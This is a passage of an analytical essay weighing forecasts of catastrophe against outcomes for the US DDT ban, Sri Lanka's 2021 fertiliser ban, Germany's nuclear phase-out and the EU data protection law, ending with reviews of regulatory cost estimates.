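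Two later bans are relevant to his warning. At the end of 1972 the United States banned nearly all farm use of the insecticide DDT, at a modest cost. In 2021 Sri Lanka banned imports of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, and yields in its next main rice season fell by about a third.

### What Borlaug predicted

In *Mankind and Civilization at Another Crossroad*, Borlaug (1971) told the Food and Agriculture Organization that chemical fertilisers and pesticides were "both absolutely necessary to cope with hunger". If "unwise legislation" denied them to farmers, he said, "then the world will be doomed but not by chemical poisoning, but from starvation". He blamed "hysterical environmentalists" for promoting such laws.

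On the natural reading, this forecast applies only if farmers in much of the world lose both kinds of chemical, though Borlaug clearly thought that losing either would be dangerous. He also made a narrower forecast, that crop losses would probably rise to 50 per cent if the United States banned every pesticide. Neither forecast was about a ban on DDT alone.

Borlaug connected DDT to these disasters by predicting what would follow a ban. He called DDT the first of the dominoes, and expected that campaigners who had succeeded against it would next attack its chemical relatives, then the other main insecticides, then weedkillers and fungicides.

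He had some evidence that crops need chemical protection. In Mexico and West Pakistan he had seen farmers grow cotton without insecticides in places where both the main pests and their natural enemies were native. The results were "disastrous". He estimated that farmers who left their crops to nature would harvest between a third and a half of what modern methods produce. He also thought organic fertiliser could do little to meet the world's needs.

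Borlaug's attachment to farm chemicals was professional rather than financial. He had worked in the chemical industry for several years, was one of the first American scientists to study DDT, and bred wheat that needed heavy doses of fertiliser. But he said that neither he nor his institute had taken money from the industry in 27 years.

### The American ban on DDT

American farmers were already giving up DDT. Annual use fell from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to just under 12 million in the early 1970s, according to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History*. Borlaug acknowledged the decline in his lecture. One reason was that insects had become resistant. EPA's *DDT* (1975), a review that Congress requested, lists eight cotton pests that were resistant in at least one state by 1972.

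The Department of Agriculture cancelled some uses of DDT in 1969, and the EPA started formal proceedings against the rest in January 1971. Thirty-one companies contested them. In April 1972 the hearing examiner recommended keeping every use that the department considered essential. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA administrator who would postpone the car exhaust limits a year later, overruled the examiner in June.

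Ruckelshaus (1972), in *Consolidated DDT Hearings*, explained that DDT lasts for years in soil and water, travels far from sprayed fields and collects in animals' fat, so that animals higher in the food chain accumulate more of it. He also thought it might cause cancer, mainly because of experiments on mice. He concluded that these long-term risks outweighed any benefit to cotton and most other crops.

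About 86 per cent of the DDT sold in the country was used on cotton, 9 per cent on peanuts and 5 per cent on soybeans. Because the ban mainly affected a fibre crop, it was a weak test of a forecast about starvation.

Ruckelshaus delayed the ban until 31 December to give farmers time to change to other pesticides (EPA, *DDT Ban Takes Effect*, 1972). He let farmers use DDT on a few minor crops for longer, and the last of those permissions ended in April 1973 (Environmental Law Reporter, *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use*, 1973). The EPA later allowed temporary use against a weevil that attacks peas and a moth that damages forests, but in 1975 it refused Louisiana's request to use DDT on cotton again (Environmental Law Reporter, *EPA Denies Request for Emergency Use of DDT in Louisiana*, 1975).

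Most cotton growers who had used DDT could switch to other insecticides. One of these, methyl parathion, was already the most common treatment for the boll weevil in every cotton state except Mississippi. It belongs to a group of chemicals that are more immediately poisonous to people than DDT. The manufacturers and the Department of Agriculture had raised this danger at the hearings. Some growers also began checking their fields for insects and spraying only when they found enough to justify it. Such programmes generally cut the number of sprayings by 30 to 40 per cent.

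### What the DDT ban cost

National spending on cotton insecticides rose by $38.3 million, from $64.6 million a year in 1971–72 to $102.9 million in 1973–74. The EPA attributed only $6.1 million of the increase to the DDT ban and added about $1.6 million for extra spraying. Its total of $7.75 million a year was about 0.5 per cent of the cost of growing cotton.

Estimates at the hearings had gone as high as $54 million. The EPA's figure may be too low, because the agency was judging its own decision and no other federal agency reviewed its report. But even the total increase in insecticide spending was well below $54 million.

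The cost was uneven. In the Southeast, where more than half of cotton farms had used DDT, about 10,000 farms each paid over $600 more a year. Some substitutes were also scarce there.

Cotton yields in Alabama, Georgia and the Carolinas averaged about 452 pounds an acre in the two years before the DDT ban and 455 in the two years after. Yields had ranged from 338 to 488 pounds since 1961, so two-year averages could easily hide a loss of a few per cent. In 1975 the EPA was still studying the ban's effect on yields.

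Of the minor crops in dispute, only cauliflower had noticeably lower yields after the ban. Growers had reported using no DDT on cauliflower in 1971, so the ban probably wasn't the cause. World grain prices rose steeply in 1973 and 1974, but American grain farmers had used almost no DDT.

The verdict for the country as a whole is *little cost came*, although southeastern cotton growers did bear a real cost. Borlaug's forecast of starvation was *not tested*. His prediction that one ban would lead to others was partly right, since the United States went on to restrict several of DDT's chemical relatives, including aldrin and dieldrin. But the restrictions stopped well short of what he feared, and farmers kept their fertilisers, weedkillers and many other insecticides.

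### Did the ban bring back malaria?

The American ban did not apply to the use of DDT against malaria, though critics often blame the ban for millions of malaria deaths in poor countries. Ruckelshaus exempted public health and quarantine work, and American companies could still export DDT. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty that restricted DDT worldwide three decades later, also lets governments spray it against insects that carry disease.

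Borlaug's example of what happens when spraying stops came from Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. Spraying the insides of houses cut malaria there from more than 2 million cases in the 1950s to 17 in 1963. The government then stopped spraying to save money. In 1968 the country had more than 16,000 cases, and by the time spraying resumed in late 1969, malaria had infected 2 million people.

The epidemic in Ceylon is strong evidence that stopping DDT spraying too soon can be disastrous, but it cannot count against the American ban, because it came three years earlier and followed a decision about Ceylon's budget.

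The ban could still have done harm indirectly by making foreign governments or aid donors reluctant to use DDT. Borlaug feared something similar, since he expected campaigners to demand a worldwide ban next. Any such effect is hard to separate from the effects of shrinking budgets and mosquitoes' growing resistance to DDT.

The public health exemption mattered because malaria programmes had no good substitute for DDT. According to Borlaug, the World Health Organization had tested more than 1,400 chemicals and found only two that showed promise, both far inferior. Cotton growers had much better alternatives. A forecast of mass death would have been far more plausible if Ruckelshaus had banned every use and export of DDT.

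### Sri Lanka bans imported fertiliser and pesticides

On 6 May 2021 the Sri Lankan government issued a regulation banning imports of chemical fertilisers, pesticides and weedkillers, according to PRCI, a food policy research programme. The country imported most of its chemical fertiliser, so the import ban was in practice close to a ban on using it.

In his 2019 election manifesto, President Gotabaya Rajapaksa had promised Sri Lankans food free of harmful chemicals. Supporters of the ban also blamed farm chemicals for widespread chronic illness. But Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes conclude in a 2023 World Bank working paper, *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare*, that the most pressing reason for the ban was a shortage of foreign currency. Sri Lanka was spending about $400 million a year on imported fertiliser.

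The government had been encouraging farmers to use the same chemicals. It paid about 86 per cent of the cost of rice farmers' fertiliser in 2019, and from mid-2020 it gave them free fertiliser for up to five acres.

Agricultural scientists and tea growers in Sri Lanka warned that yields would fall. Some advocates of organic farming were also appalled. Thilak Kariyawasam, president of the Lanka Organic Agriculture Movement, said that soil needs two or three seasons to develop the microbes that improve it, and that farmers had needed government support meanwhile. The German Green Party's Heinrich Böll Foundation later described the policy, in the full title of an article, as an example of "how not to promote green technology" (*Overnight conversion to 'exclusively organic agriculture' in Sri Lanka*, 2022).

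The complete ban formally ended on 31 July, after less than three months, when the government replaced it with a requirement for import licences. However, PRCI reported that officials had not issued any. After farmers protested, the government lifted the remaining restrictions in November. That was too late for the main rice crop, which farmers sow in September and harvest by March.

### The rice harvest

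Ghose and colleagues used customs records to compare imports of the banned fertilisers with imports of products that were still legal, another use of the difference-in-differences method. Fertiliser imports fell by more than 99 per cent within four months, an effect so large that the choice of comparison products hardly matters.

Government statistics showed rice yields more than 30 per cent lower in the 2022 main season than a year earlier. The researchers' own estimate, from satellite images and weather records, was a fall of 32 per cent. Farmers had planted about the same area, so the harvest shrank because each field produced less. *Global Press Journal* had reported an expert estimate of about 33 per cent before national figures were available, which makes this one of the more accurate warnings on record. (Global Press Journal also found that one northern district's harvest had fallen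 by half.)

The two measurements are not fully independent, because the researchers calibrated their satellite model on official yields. The ban also covered the whole country, so there were no unaffected rice farmers for comparison. Weather or the lack of pesticides may therefore explain part of the loss. But the fall in yields was the largest in a decade, as Ghose notes in a presentation of the results, and it came just after fertiliser imports had almost stopped.

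One study appears to disagree. *The Impact of Chemical Fertilizer Ban on the Paddy Sector* (Niwarthana, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2023) found that national rice output and yields fell, but found no significant effect on yields or incomes in a sample of matched farms. The paper attributes the matched-farm result to the ban's quick reversal. Matching compares farms that are alike in other respects, so it may also miss a loss that nearly every farm suffered.

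Figures for calendar year 2021 can also mislead. UFM's *Sri Lanka's Environmental Suicide* points out that farmers planted some of that year's crops before the ban, and that some crops harvested after the ban ended had started growing without fertiliser.

Sri Lanka usually grows enough rice for itself, but its imports rose from 15,770 tonnes in 2020 to 147,091 tonnes in 2021. Over 90 per cent of the 2021 imports came in the last two months of the year. Food prices rose strongly.

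Export crops suffered as well. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution*, a study of whether organic fertiliser could have replaced the chemicals, describes severe losses in Sri Lanka's plantation crops, of which tea is the most important export. Ghose and colleagues found that within a year, exports by the firms most dependent on fertiliser fell by 33 per cent relative to those of less dependent firms. That figure compares two groups of exporters and does not mean that the country's farm exports fell by a third.

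### The ban and the collapse of 2022

In 2022 Sri Lanka ran out of foreign currency, defaulted on its foreign debt and forced its president from office. People who dislike organic farming sometimes attribute all of this to the ban.

The crisis began before the fertiliser ban. The government cut taxes in 2019, and the pandemic then removed most of the income from tourism, the country's main source of foreign currency. By March 2020 the government was banning other imports to save dollars. The currency shortage therefore helped cause the fertiliser ban, which then made the shortage worse.

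Ghose and colleagues estimated the damage with a model of the Sri Lankan economy. They raised the cost of importing fertiliser until its price in the model rose as much as the real price had, from $0.31 a kilogram in 2019 to $0.58 in 2022, and left everything else at its 2019 level. The average loss was equivalent to 1.5 per cent of income. Farmers lost 4 to 8 per cent, depending on where they lived, and other workers lost at most 3.2 per cent.

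The model also shows how badly the ban served its financial purpose:

saving on fertiliser imports = $11.5 million

loss of farm exports = $137.7 million

net loss of foreign currency = 137.7 − 11.5 = $126.2 million

These rough estimates could be too high or too low. They include some harm the ban didn't cause, because part of the rise in fertiliser prices came from the world market. But the model treats the ban as a price rise to which farmers can adjust, whereas in 2021 many could hardly buy fertiliser at any price. The largest fall in any crop's yield in the model is 14.3 per cent, less than half the measured fall for rice.

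Even if the true loss of currency was several times larger, it was small compared with Sri Lanka's foreign debts of tens of billions of dollars. The ban deepened the crisis and added to public anger, but the country would probably have defaulted anyway.

The crisis also prolonged the shortage of fertiliser. The war in Ukraine helped push world fertiliser prices to record levels in 2022, and the rupee lost nearly 45 per cent of its value against the dollar that year. Farmers therefore still lacked fertiliser long after the ban ended, and the ban was only partly the cause of poor harvests later in 2022.

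### Why the two bans ended differently

| | United States, DDT | Sri Lanka, farm chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| What the ban covered | One insecticide, mostly used on cotton | Imported synthetic fertilisers, pesticides and weedkillers |
| Use beforehand | Down about 85 per cent from its peak | Heavily subsidised |
| Notice | Proceedings from 1971, then six months after the order | Weeks at most |
| Substitutes | Other insecticides already on sale | Far too little organic fertiliser |
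| Effect on the main crop | Southeastern cotton yields roughly level | Rice yields down by about a third |
| Relief | Temporary permits for two pests | Abandoned after about six months |

The most important difference between the bans was what the chemicals do. A cotton grower who loses one insecticide can spray another, but a crop takes nitrogen out of the soil every season, and a farmer who cannot replace it from some source will harvest less.

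Organic fertiliser does contain nitrogen, but very little by weight. Suppose that a hectare of rice needs 100 kilograms of nitrogen. Urea, a common synthetic fertiliser, is 46 per cent nitrogen, and a typical compost might contain 1.5 per cent:

urea needed = 100 ÷ 0.46 = 217 kilograms

compost needed = 100 ÷ 0.015 = 6,667 kilograms

To replace synthetic fertiliser with compost, a farmer would need about thirty times the weight, and the crop covers hundreds of thousands of hectares. Compost also releases its nitrogen slowly, so much of it may come too late for the crop. IWMI, a water management research institute, adds that Sri Lanka had spent years promoting rice varieties bred to grow with plenty of synthetic fertiliser.

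Several years' notice of the ban would probably have reduced the damage, as Kariyawasam argued, but it would not have saved the foreign currency that the government wanted to save. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* examined how much organic material Sri Lanka had or could obtain for its four main crops, and none of its scenarios provided enough nitrogen for rice and the plantation crops. Even after a gradual transition, the country would have had to import organic fertiliser to maintain its yields. The study found that this would cost more foreign currency than buying chemical fertiliser, and that importing rice to make up the shortfall would cost more still.

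### How far Sri Lanka tests Borlaug's forecast

Sri Lanka arguably met Borlaug's condition, because its government denied farmers both chemical fertilisers and pesticides, partly on environmental grounds. The United States never did this. Borlaug had also identified the main weakness of such a ban. Thirty years after his forecast, Borlaug (2001) was still telling audiences that farmers should use all the organic fertiliser they could get, but that there was not enough of it to feed six billion people.

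His estimate of the loss was too high for a single season. He had expected farmers without modern methods to lose half to two-thirds of their yield, but Sri Lankan rice farmers lost about a third. They still had improved seed, some found fertiliser on the black market, and their soil probably held nutrients from earlier years. A second full season without imports might have brought the loss closer to his estimate.

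The agronomists' warnings about the harvest came true, but mass starvation did not follow. The ban itself was *a real cost short of ruin* for the country as a whole, and a severe one for farmers. The government limited the damage by abandoning the policy and buying rice abroad. Borlaug's forecast of global starvation remains *not tested*, because the world as a whole cannot buy food from elsewhere as Sri Lanka did.

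## Real costs short of ruin: Germany's nuclear exit and Europe's data protection law

Sri Lanka's farmers could see the damage from the fertiliser ban as soon as they harvested their rice. The harm from other restrictions is much harder to see. Germany began closing its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and in 2018 the European Union (EU) limited what companies could do with personal data. Opponents of both measures warned of a collapse that did not come, but economists who estimated what would have happened without the measures found large losses.

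### Closing the reactors

Before 2011, Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power, which had been controversial since the 1970s. A centre-left government agreed around 2000 to shut every reactor by 2022, but Angela Merkel's centre-right government later extended the deadline for the newest ones into the 2030s (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*). Days after the 2011 Fukushima accident, following large protests, Merkel suspended those extensions and took eight of the 17 reactors offline. By May she had returned to the 2022 deadline.

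The eight reactors never restarted. Three more closed between 2015 and 2019, and another three at the end of 2021. The last three closed on 15 April 2023, after the government gave them a few extra months during a gas shortage.

In 2011 grid operators warned that the closures could cause winter blackouts, especially in the south, and industry leaders warned that expensive power would drive factories abroad. Germany lost more than 8 gigawatts of capacity, close to 5 per cent of its total, almost overnight. This was a fairly direct test of the blackout forecast, and no general blackout followed. According to the network regulator, the average customer went without power for about 15 minutes in 2011 and about 13 minutes in 2023.

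The warning may have helped prevent what it described, because the regulator lined up old fossil-fuel plants as a winter reserve. *Green governments* (2020), a study of German state politics, attributes Germany's ability to do without the reactors to its good connections with the European power market.

### Why electricity prices fell anyway

Someone who compared Germany before and after the closures could easily conclude that they had cost nothing. These are Jarvis and colleagues' figures, with prices in 2017 dollars:

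| | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price per megawatt-hour | $70.70 | $41.80 |
| Net electricity exports, terawatt-hours | 3.5 | 33.5 |
| Renewable capacity, gigawatts | 52.1 | 112.5 |

Coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, even though renewable capacity had more than doubled. Coal had become cheaper, and much of the new wind and solar power made up for the lost nuclear output. If the reactors had stayed open, that power could have displaced coal.

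To estimate how much coal the reactors would have displaced, Jarvis and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million hourly records of power plants from 2015 to 2017. The model predicted each plant's output from electricity demand, the weather, fuel prices and the availability of other plants. It treated each border connection as a plant too, so that imports could rise or fall.

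The researchers then supposed that the closed reactors were still running at 80 per cent of capacity on average. They subtracted that output from the demand that other plants had to meet, and used the model to predict what each plant would have produced. They estimated the effect of the closures as the difference between this prediction and the model's prediction with the reactors closed. In tests on records held back from training, the model explained 93 per cent of the variation in plants' yearly output, but only 61 per cent of the hourly variation.

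| Source | Yearly change caused by the closures, terawatt-hours |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | −53.2 |
| Hard coal | +28.5 |
| Net imports | +10.2 |
| Gas | +8.3 |

Lignite, a soft and dirty form of coal, filled most of the remaining gap. The closures raised the wholesale electricity price by $1.80 per megawatt-hour, or 3.9 per cent. A household that uses 3.5 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $6.30 more per year if suppliers passed on the whole increase.

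### Deaths from coal smoke

The extra air pollution did far more harm. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that it killed more than 1,100 people a year, mostly because hard coal plants ran more. If that is right, the closures had caused over 7,000 deaths by the end of 2017. Carbon dioxide emissions from power stations were 13 per cent higher than they would have been without the closures.

To put the deaths and the other effects on one scale, the researchers valued each life at $7.9 million, a figure meant to reflect what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying:

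cost of deaths = 1,100 × $7.9 million = $8.7 billion a year

The estimate also included $1.6 billion for more expensive generation, $1.8 billion for climate damage and $0.2 billion for illness, minus $0.2 billion for lower accident risk and less nuclear waste. The total, before rounding, was $12.2 billion a year.

The number of deaths is less certain than the amount of coal burned. A second method, which used readings from air pollution monitors, put the cost of deaths at only $4.3 billion a year, or about 540 deaths at the same value per life. The two results differ by a factor of two, though the researchers call them remarkably consistent. Part of the difference arises because the second method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, and smoke travels further.

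Jarvis and the same co-authors (2022) lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in a revised version that a journal published under the same title. This range deserves more weight than the original $12.2 billion. Air pollution deaths still account for most of the total. A later preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also finds that the closures led to avoidable carbon emissions.

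### Could the closures still have been worth it?

Supporters of the exit can argue that it encouraged investment in renewables. In the original version, Jarvis and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that, without the closures, Germany would have produced 30 terawatt-hours less renewable power a year by 2017. This lowered their estimate of the exit's cost from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Using a much lower value per life, $3 million, reduced the estimate to $6.4 billion.

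The strongest reason for closing reactors is the risk of an accident, which could be enormously expensive. High estimates put the cost of Fukushima at about $750 billion. Jarvis and colleagues worked out how likely such an accident would have to be to justify the closures, assuming that the reactors would otherwise have shut ten years later, by 2032:

cost over 21 years = 21 × $12 billion ≈ $250 billion

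chance of an accident needed = 250 ÷ 750 = 33 per cent

At the low end of the revised range, €3 billion (roughly $3.4 billion) a year, the same calculation gives about 10 per cent. The real risk was probably much lower. One estimate the researchers cite gives a 50 per cent chance of an accident as bad as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had under 4 per cent of the world's reactors. If they were as dangerous as the average, Germany's chance of such an accident over 21 years was about 1 per cent at most. A government would have to be extremely averse to risk to pay this much to avoid so small a chance of catastrophe.

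Others defend the exit because of cost. *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024) argues that nuclear power is likely to be too expensive for Germany's future supply, since solar and wind are already cheaper. That is a better argument against building new reactors than for closing old ones, which had already been paid for. Jarvis and colleagues assume that the old reactors cost only about $10 per megawatt-hour to run. By one estimate, keeping all 17 open would have required about €8.5 billion of investment, but closing them also required spending on replacement plants.

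The companies that owned the reactors lost about $1.6 billion a year in operating profit on their nuclear business. They also owned many coal and gas plants, which earned more as a result, so they lost less overall than their complaints about the reactors might suggest. People who breathed the pollution from those plants were not compensated. Even so, 81 per cent of Germans supported the exit in a 2015 survey.

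### The gas crisis of 2022

After Russia cut its gas deliveries in 2022, gas and electricity prices soared in Germany, and chemical companies and other heavy users of energy reduced production. Anyone who in 2011 had forecast industrial decline could claim to have been right.

The timing suggests that gas was the main cause. Industry had operated without eight reactors for more than a decade, and the phase-out had raised wholesale prices by an estimated 3.9 per cent up to 2017. However, Germany would have needed less gas to make electricity if it had kept more nuclear power, so the earlier closures probably made the crisis somewhat worse. Jarvis and colleagues' data end in 2017, so they cannot be used to estimate how much worse, or what the final closures of April 2023 cost.

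The verdict on the nuclear exit up to 2017 is *a real cost short of ruin*. The later forecast of industrial decline is harder to judge because the effects of the gas crisis are difficult to separate from those of the closures.

### What the data protection law required

The EU passed its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began applying it on 25 May 2018. The law gave people the right to see, correct and erase the data companies held about them. App developers had to ask permission before using customers' data for purposes such as targeted advertising, as NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* explains. Companies anywhere in the world had to comply if they handled the data of EU residents. The maximum fine was €20 million or 4 per cent of annual revenue, whichever was larger.

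While the EU was drafting the law, advertisers and technology companies warned that it would destroy jobs, cut the advertising income that pays for free services and discourage start-ups. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports that worldwide revenue from mobile advertising instead rose from $80.7 billion in 2016 to $189.2 billion in 2019. But much of that growth came from outside Europe, so it is weak evidence that the law was harmless.

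Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 app developers in Germany in October 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey could not reach developers who had left the business.

### A million apps disappear

Janßen and colleagues measured the wider effect by tracking 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store, the main app shop for Android phones, from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by almost a million, or about 32 per cent, between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. About 100,000 apps had disappeared each quarter before the law, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it took effect.

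Few people used the apps that vanished, though their disappearance looks like the collapse that opponents had forecast. The apps accounted for about 3.3 per cent of all app use, measured by the number of new user ratings. Developers had probably more or less abandoned most of them.

The law may not have been the main reason the apps disappeared. Kollnig and Binns (2022) replied in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* that Google was removing many apps from its store at the time. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it removed many that did not. In their full reply (University of Oxford, 2022), they point out that more than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, over a month before the law took effect. The number of apps in Apple's store fell by only about a tenth in the quarters after the law, and it had already been falling.

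Janßen and colleagues could not rule this out by comparing regions, because the law affected developers nearly everywhere. Of the apps made in the EU, 42.1 per cent disappeared in the following year. In six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the figure ranged from 37.7 to 50 per cent. The researchers interpret the similar rates as a sign of the law's reach, but they would also be similar if Google had removed old apps regardless of origin.

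Their other evidence has the same weakness. Apps that asked for sensitive information were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter, and rarely updated apps were also more likely to disappear. But Google was removing outdated apps and apps that collected sensitive information without a privacy policy. Kollnig and Binns therefore have the stronger argument about the apps that disappeared.

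### The apps that nobody launched

The more important loss is the apps that were never made. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent after the law. They often discovered an app months after its launch, which would have made them undercount recent launches, so they corrected for this by comparing groups of apps at the same age.

If developers could tell which apps would succeed, they would have dropped only the hopeless ones and users would have lost little. They evidently could not. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, almost as much as the number of launches. Before the law, developers launched roughly 200,000 apps a quarter, of which about 5 per cent became this popular within a year:

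popular apps before = 200,000 × 0.05 = 10,000 a quarter

popular apps missing afterwards = 10,000 × 0.40 = 4,000 a quarter

Other apps could replace some of these. Janßen and colleagues estimated how easily users switch between apps on a scale from 0, where no app replaces another any better than going without, to 1, where all apps are interchangeable. Their estimate was 0.361. In their model, the benefit to users is roughly proportional to the number of apps raised to the power of 1 minus this figure:

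share of apps remaining = 1 − 0.472 = 0.528

share of benefit remaining ≈ 0.528^0.639 ≈ 0.66

Users would therefore lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps (32 per cent in the full model). This is a forecast for the long run, when apps launched before the law are gone. It assumes that the missing apps would have been as good as the others, which slightly overstates the loss because launches fell a little more than successes did.

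Google's clear-out explains the disappearance of existing apps better than the drop in launches. Stricter reviews at Google may have kept some new apps out, but launches in Apple's store also fell by about half. Launches began to fall in both stores before the law took effect, either because developers were preparing for it or because the market was maturing and fewer good ideas remained. If the law caused only half of the decline, the same calculation gives a loss of about 16 per cent, which is still a lot for something that hundreds of millions of people use every day.

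Jia and colleagues (2021), whom Janßen and colleagues cite, also found that venture investment in EU start-ups fell behind investment in American ones after the law took effect. Some investors may have moved their money from EU companies to American ones, which would have widened the gap.

### How much privacy did Europeans gain?

The law was meant to protect privacy, so any loss of apps has to be weighed against any gain in privacy. The share of new apps that asked for at least one kind of sensitive information fell from about 50 per cent before the law to about 44 per cent afterwards, though part of that fall continued an earlier trend. Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021), in *Before and after GDPR*, examined nearly two million Android apps and found little change in how many contained tools that let other companies track users.

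These results suggest a modest gain, but tracker counts do not measure the value of the right to have one's data erased, or the number of abuses that fear of fines prevented. By April 2022 European authorities had imposed more than 1,000 fines, totalling over €1.6 billion. Janßen and colleagues did not put a value on privacy, so their results do not show that the law did more harm than good.

Later evidence suggests that people are also poor at predicting how developers will respond to limits on tracking. In 2021 Apple began making apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many in the industry expected developers to start charging for apps. PPC Land reported in 2026 that a study by Kesler, one of Janßen's co-authors, followed 580,000 apps for four years and found that they had not. Apps collected more data instead. Apple's rule is a company policy,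 so the study is weak evidence of the size of the EU law's effects.

The data protection law has most likely done real harm short of ruin, though the evidence is weaker than for Germany because there are no records of apps that were never made, while the German study could draw on records of real coal plants.

### Why the forecasts missed the real losses

People would have noticed a blackout within seconds and known whom to blame. The deaths from coal smoke were harder to notice because they made up only about one in every 800 deaths in Germany, and no doctor could tell which ones the nuclear closures had caused. The apps that developers never made because of the data protection law were even less visible, since users didn't know what they were missing.

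Forecasters had good reason to warn of blackouts, a visible harm that gets the attention of voters and ministers. A statistical rise in heart and lung disease is harder to campaign on. Warning of it would also have been awkward for the German utilities, because the smoke came from their own coal plants. Yet a forecast of a thousand extra deaths a year would have been much closer to the truth than the forecasts of blackouts.

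Supporters of a restriction therefore can't conclude that it did little harm just because the forecast of ruin failed. Someone who checked only whether Germany had avoided blackouts would have missed nearly all the harm from its nuclear exit.

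## What reviews of many regulations found

Researchers studied Germany's reactor closures and Europe's data protection law closely because both were large and controversial. Such cases are a poor guide to how estimates usually turn out, so several reviews have collected dozens of more ordinary regulations and compared estimates of their costs made beforehand with estimates made afterward. Government agencies overestimated costs more often than they underestimated them, though less consistently than campaigners claim. Industry's estimates were much further off.

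These reviews measure errors in cost estimates. They provide little evidence about forecasts of ruin, which agencies seldom make, and most of the rules they cover limit pollution or workplace dangers without banning anything.

### The main reviews

The consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett made the earliest known comparison for the EPA in 1980, using capital spending under five pollution rules. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) reported to Congress on OSHA's estimates. Hart Hodges collected industry's estimates for 12 rules in 1997, and Harrington and colleagues judged agencies' estimates for 25 rules in 1999. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations for the president, published a comparison in 2005. Oosterhuis and colleagues studied European Union directives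 in 2006.

Simpson's *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) summarises most of this work. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2021), Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton were stricter, using only peer-reviewed studies. They found 28, covering 13 EPA rules.

| Review | Sample | Whose estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, 1980 | 5 pollution rules | Industry and the EPA | Industry too high for 4, the EPA too high for 3 |
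| Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 | 8 workplace rules | OSHA | Of 6 with usable figures, 4 too high, 1 too low, 1 about right |
| Hodges, 1997 | 12 environmental and workplace rules | Industry | All 12 too high, 11 of them more than double the outcome |
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 | 25 rules, mostly American | Agencies | Total cost: 12 too high, 2 too low, 5 about right, 6 unclear |
| OMB, 2005 | 40 comparable federal rules | Agencies | 16 too high, 12 too low, 12 about right |
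| Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2006 | 5 EU directives | Regulators, as Simpson counts them | 4 at least double the outcome, 1 about right |
| Fraas and colleagues, 2021 | 13 EPA rules | The EPA | No general direction. Total cost known for 3 rules: 2 too high, 1 about right |

The samples in these rows overlap, so adding the rows together would count some regulations more than once. Harrington's list includes all six of the workplace comparisons, and OMB took nine of its rules from the same researchers.

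People also quote Harrington's results in several versions. The abstract of the 1999 paper gives 12 estimates as too high and 6 as too low, but the 6 refers to cost per unit. For total cost, the paper's table shows only 2 estimates that were too low. The 2000 journal version covers 28 rules, with 14 estimates too high and 3 too low. Simpson reports the journal version's results as 15 too high, 3 too low and 11 about right, which adds up to 29 rules rather than 28.

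The difference between total cost and unit cost matters more than the exact counts. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in all, but only 60 do. The total is $12 million, so the agency's estimate of total cost was 67 per cent too high, although its estimate of the cost per factory was correct. Harrington and colleagues counted an estimate as accurate if the outcome was within 25 per cent of it. By that standard the EPA and OSHA overestimated unit costs for six rules, underestimated them for six and got seven about right. State and foreign agencies overestimated them for six rules out of seven.

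American agencies may also have become better at estimating costs. All five federal estimates from before 1981, when the White House began to review such analyses more closely, overstated total cost. Of the 11 later estimates that the researchers could judge, five were too high, two were too low and four were about right.

European results vary in the same way. Simpson cites a British review in which five of eight cost estimates were too high and two were too low. The forecast cost of eight Dutch environmental rules was slightly over €12 billion, only 13 per cent more than the actual cost. Oosterhuis and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the Netherlands' unusually good statistics.

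### Industry's estimates

Forecasts of ruin usually come from the industries that a rule would affect, so reviews of industry estimates are more relevant. There are fewer of these reviews, but they agree that industry estimates tended to be too high. Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett found that the EPA's forecasts of capital spending ranged from 26 per cent below the outcome to 156 per cent above it, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. The Stockholm Environment Institute found in 2002 that the figures companies presented in negotiations were consistently higher than the eventual costs.

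California's low-emission vehicle rule allows a direct comparison. In 1994 the state's Air Resources Board expected the technology to add $114 to the cost of a car, while an industry study put the figure at $788. According to Harrington and colleagues, a 1998 survey found that it cost $83:

state's estimate = 114 ÷ 83 = 1.4 times the outcome

industry's estimate = 788 ÷ 83 = 9.5 times the outcome

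The board ran that survey itself, so it was assessing its own work. Other estimates of the rule's cost differ widely, mainly because only some analysts include indirect costs.

Hodges's results also call for some caution. Harrington and colleagues point out that some of his comparisons are between an early forecast and a later one, not a measured cost, and that he did not account for how much pollution would have fallen without the rules. Correcting these flaws could shrink the gaps he found, but the flaws would have to be very large to explain why 11 of the 12 estimates were more than double the outcome.

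Industry's figures also enter government estimates, because agencies depend on companies for data. Public Citizen's *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004) reports that companies often supply figures only in confidence, so no one else can check them. In 1977 an industry council estimated the cost of an OSHA policy on cancer-causing chemicals from seven of the thousands of suspected substances, which it had chosen to show the maximum burden. To estimate what a formaldehyde limit would cost foundries, OSHA's consultant visited two of about 4,000.

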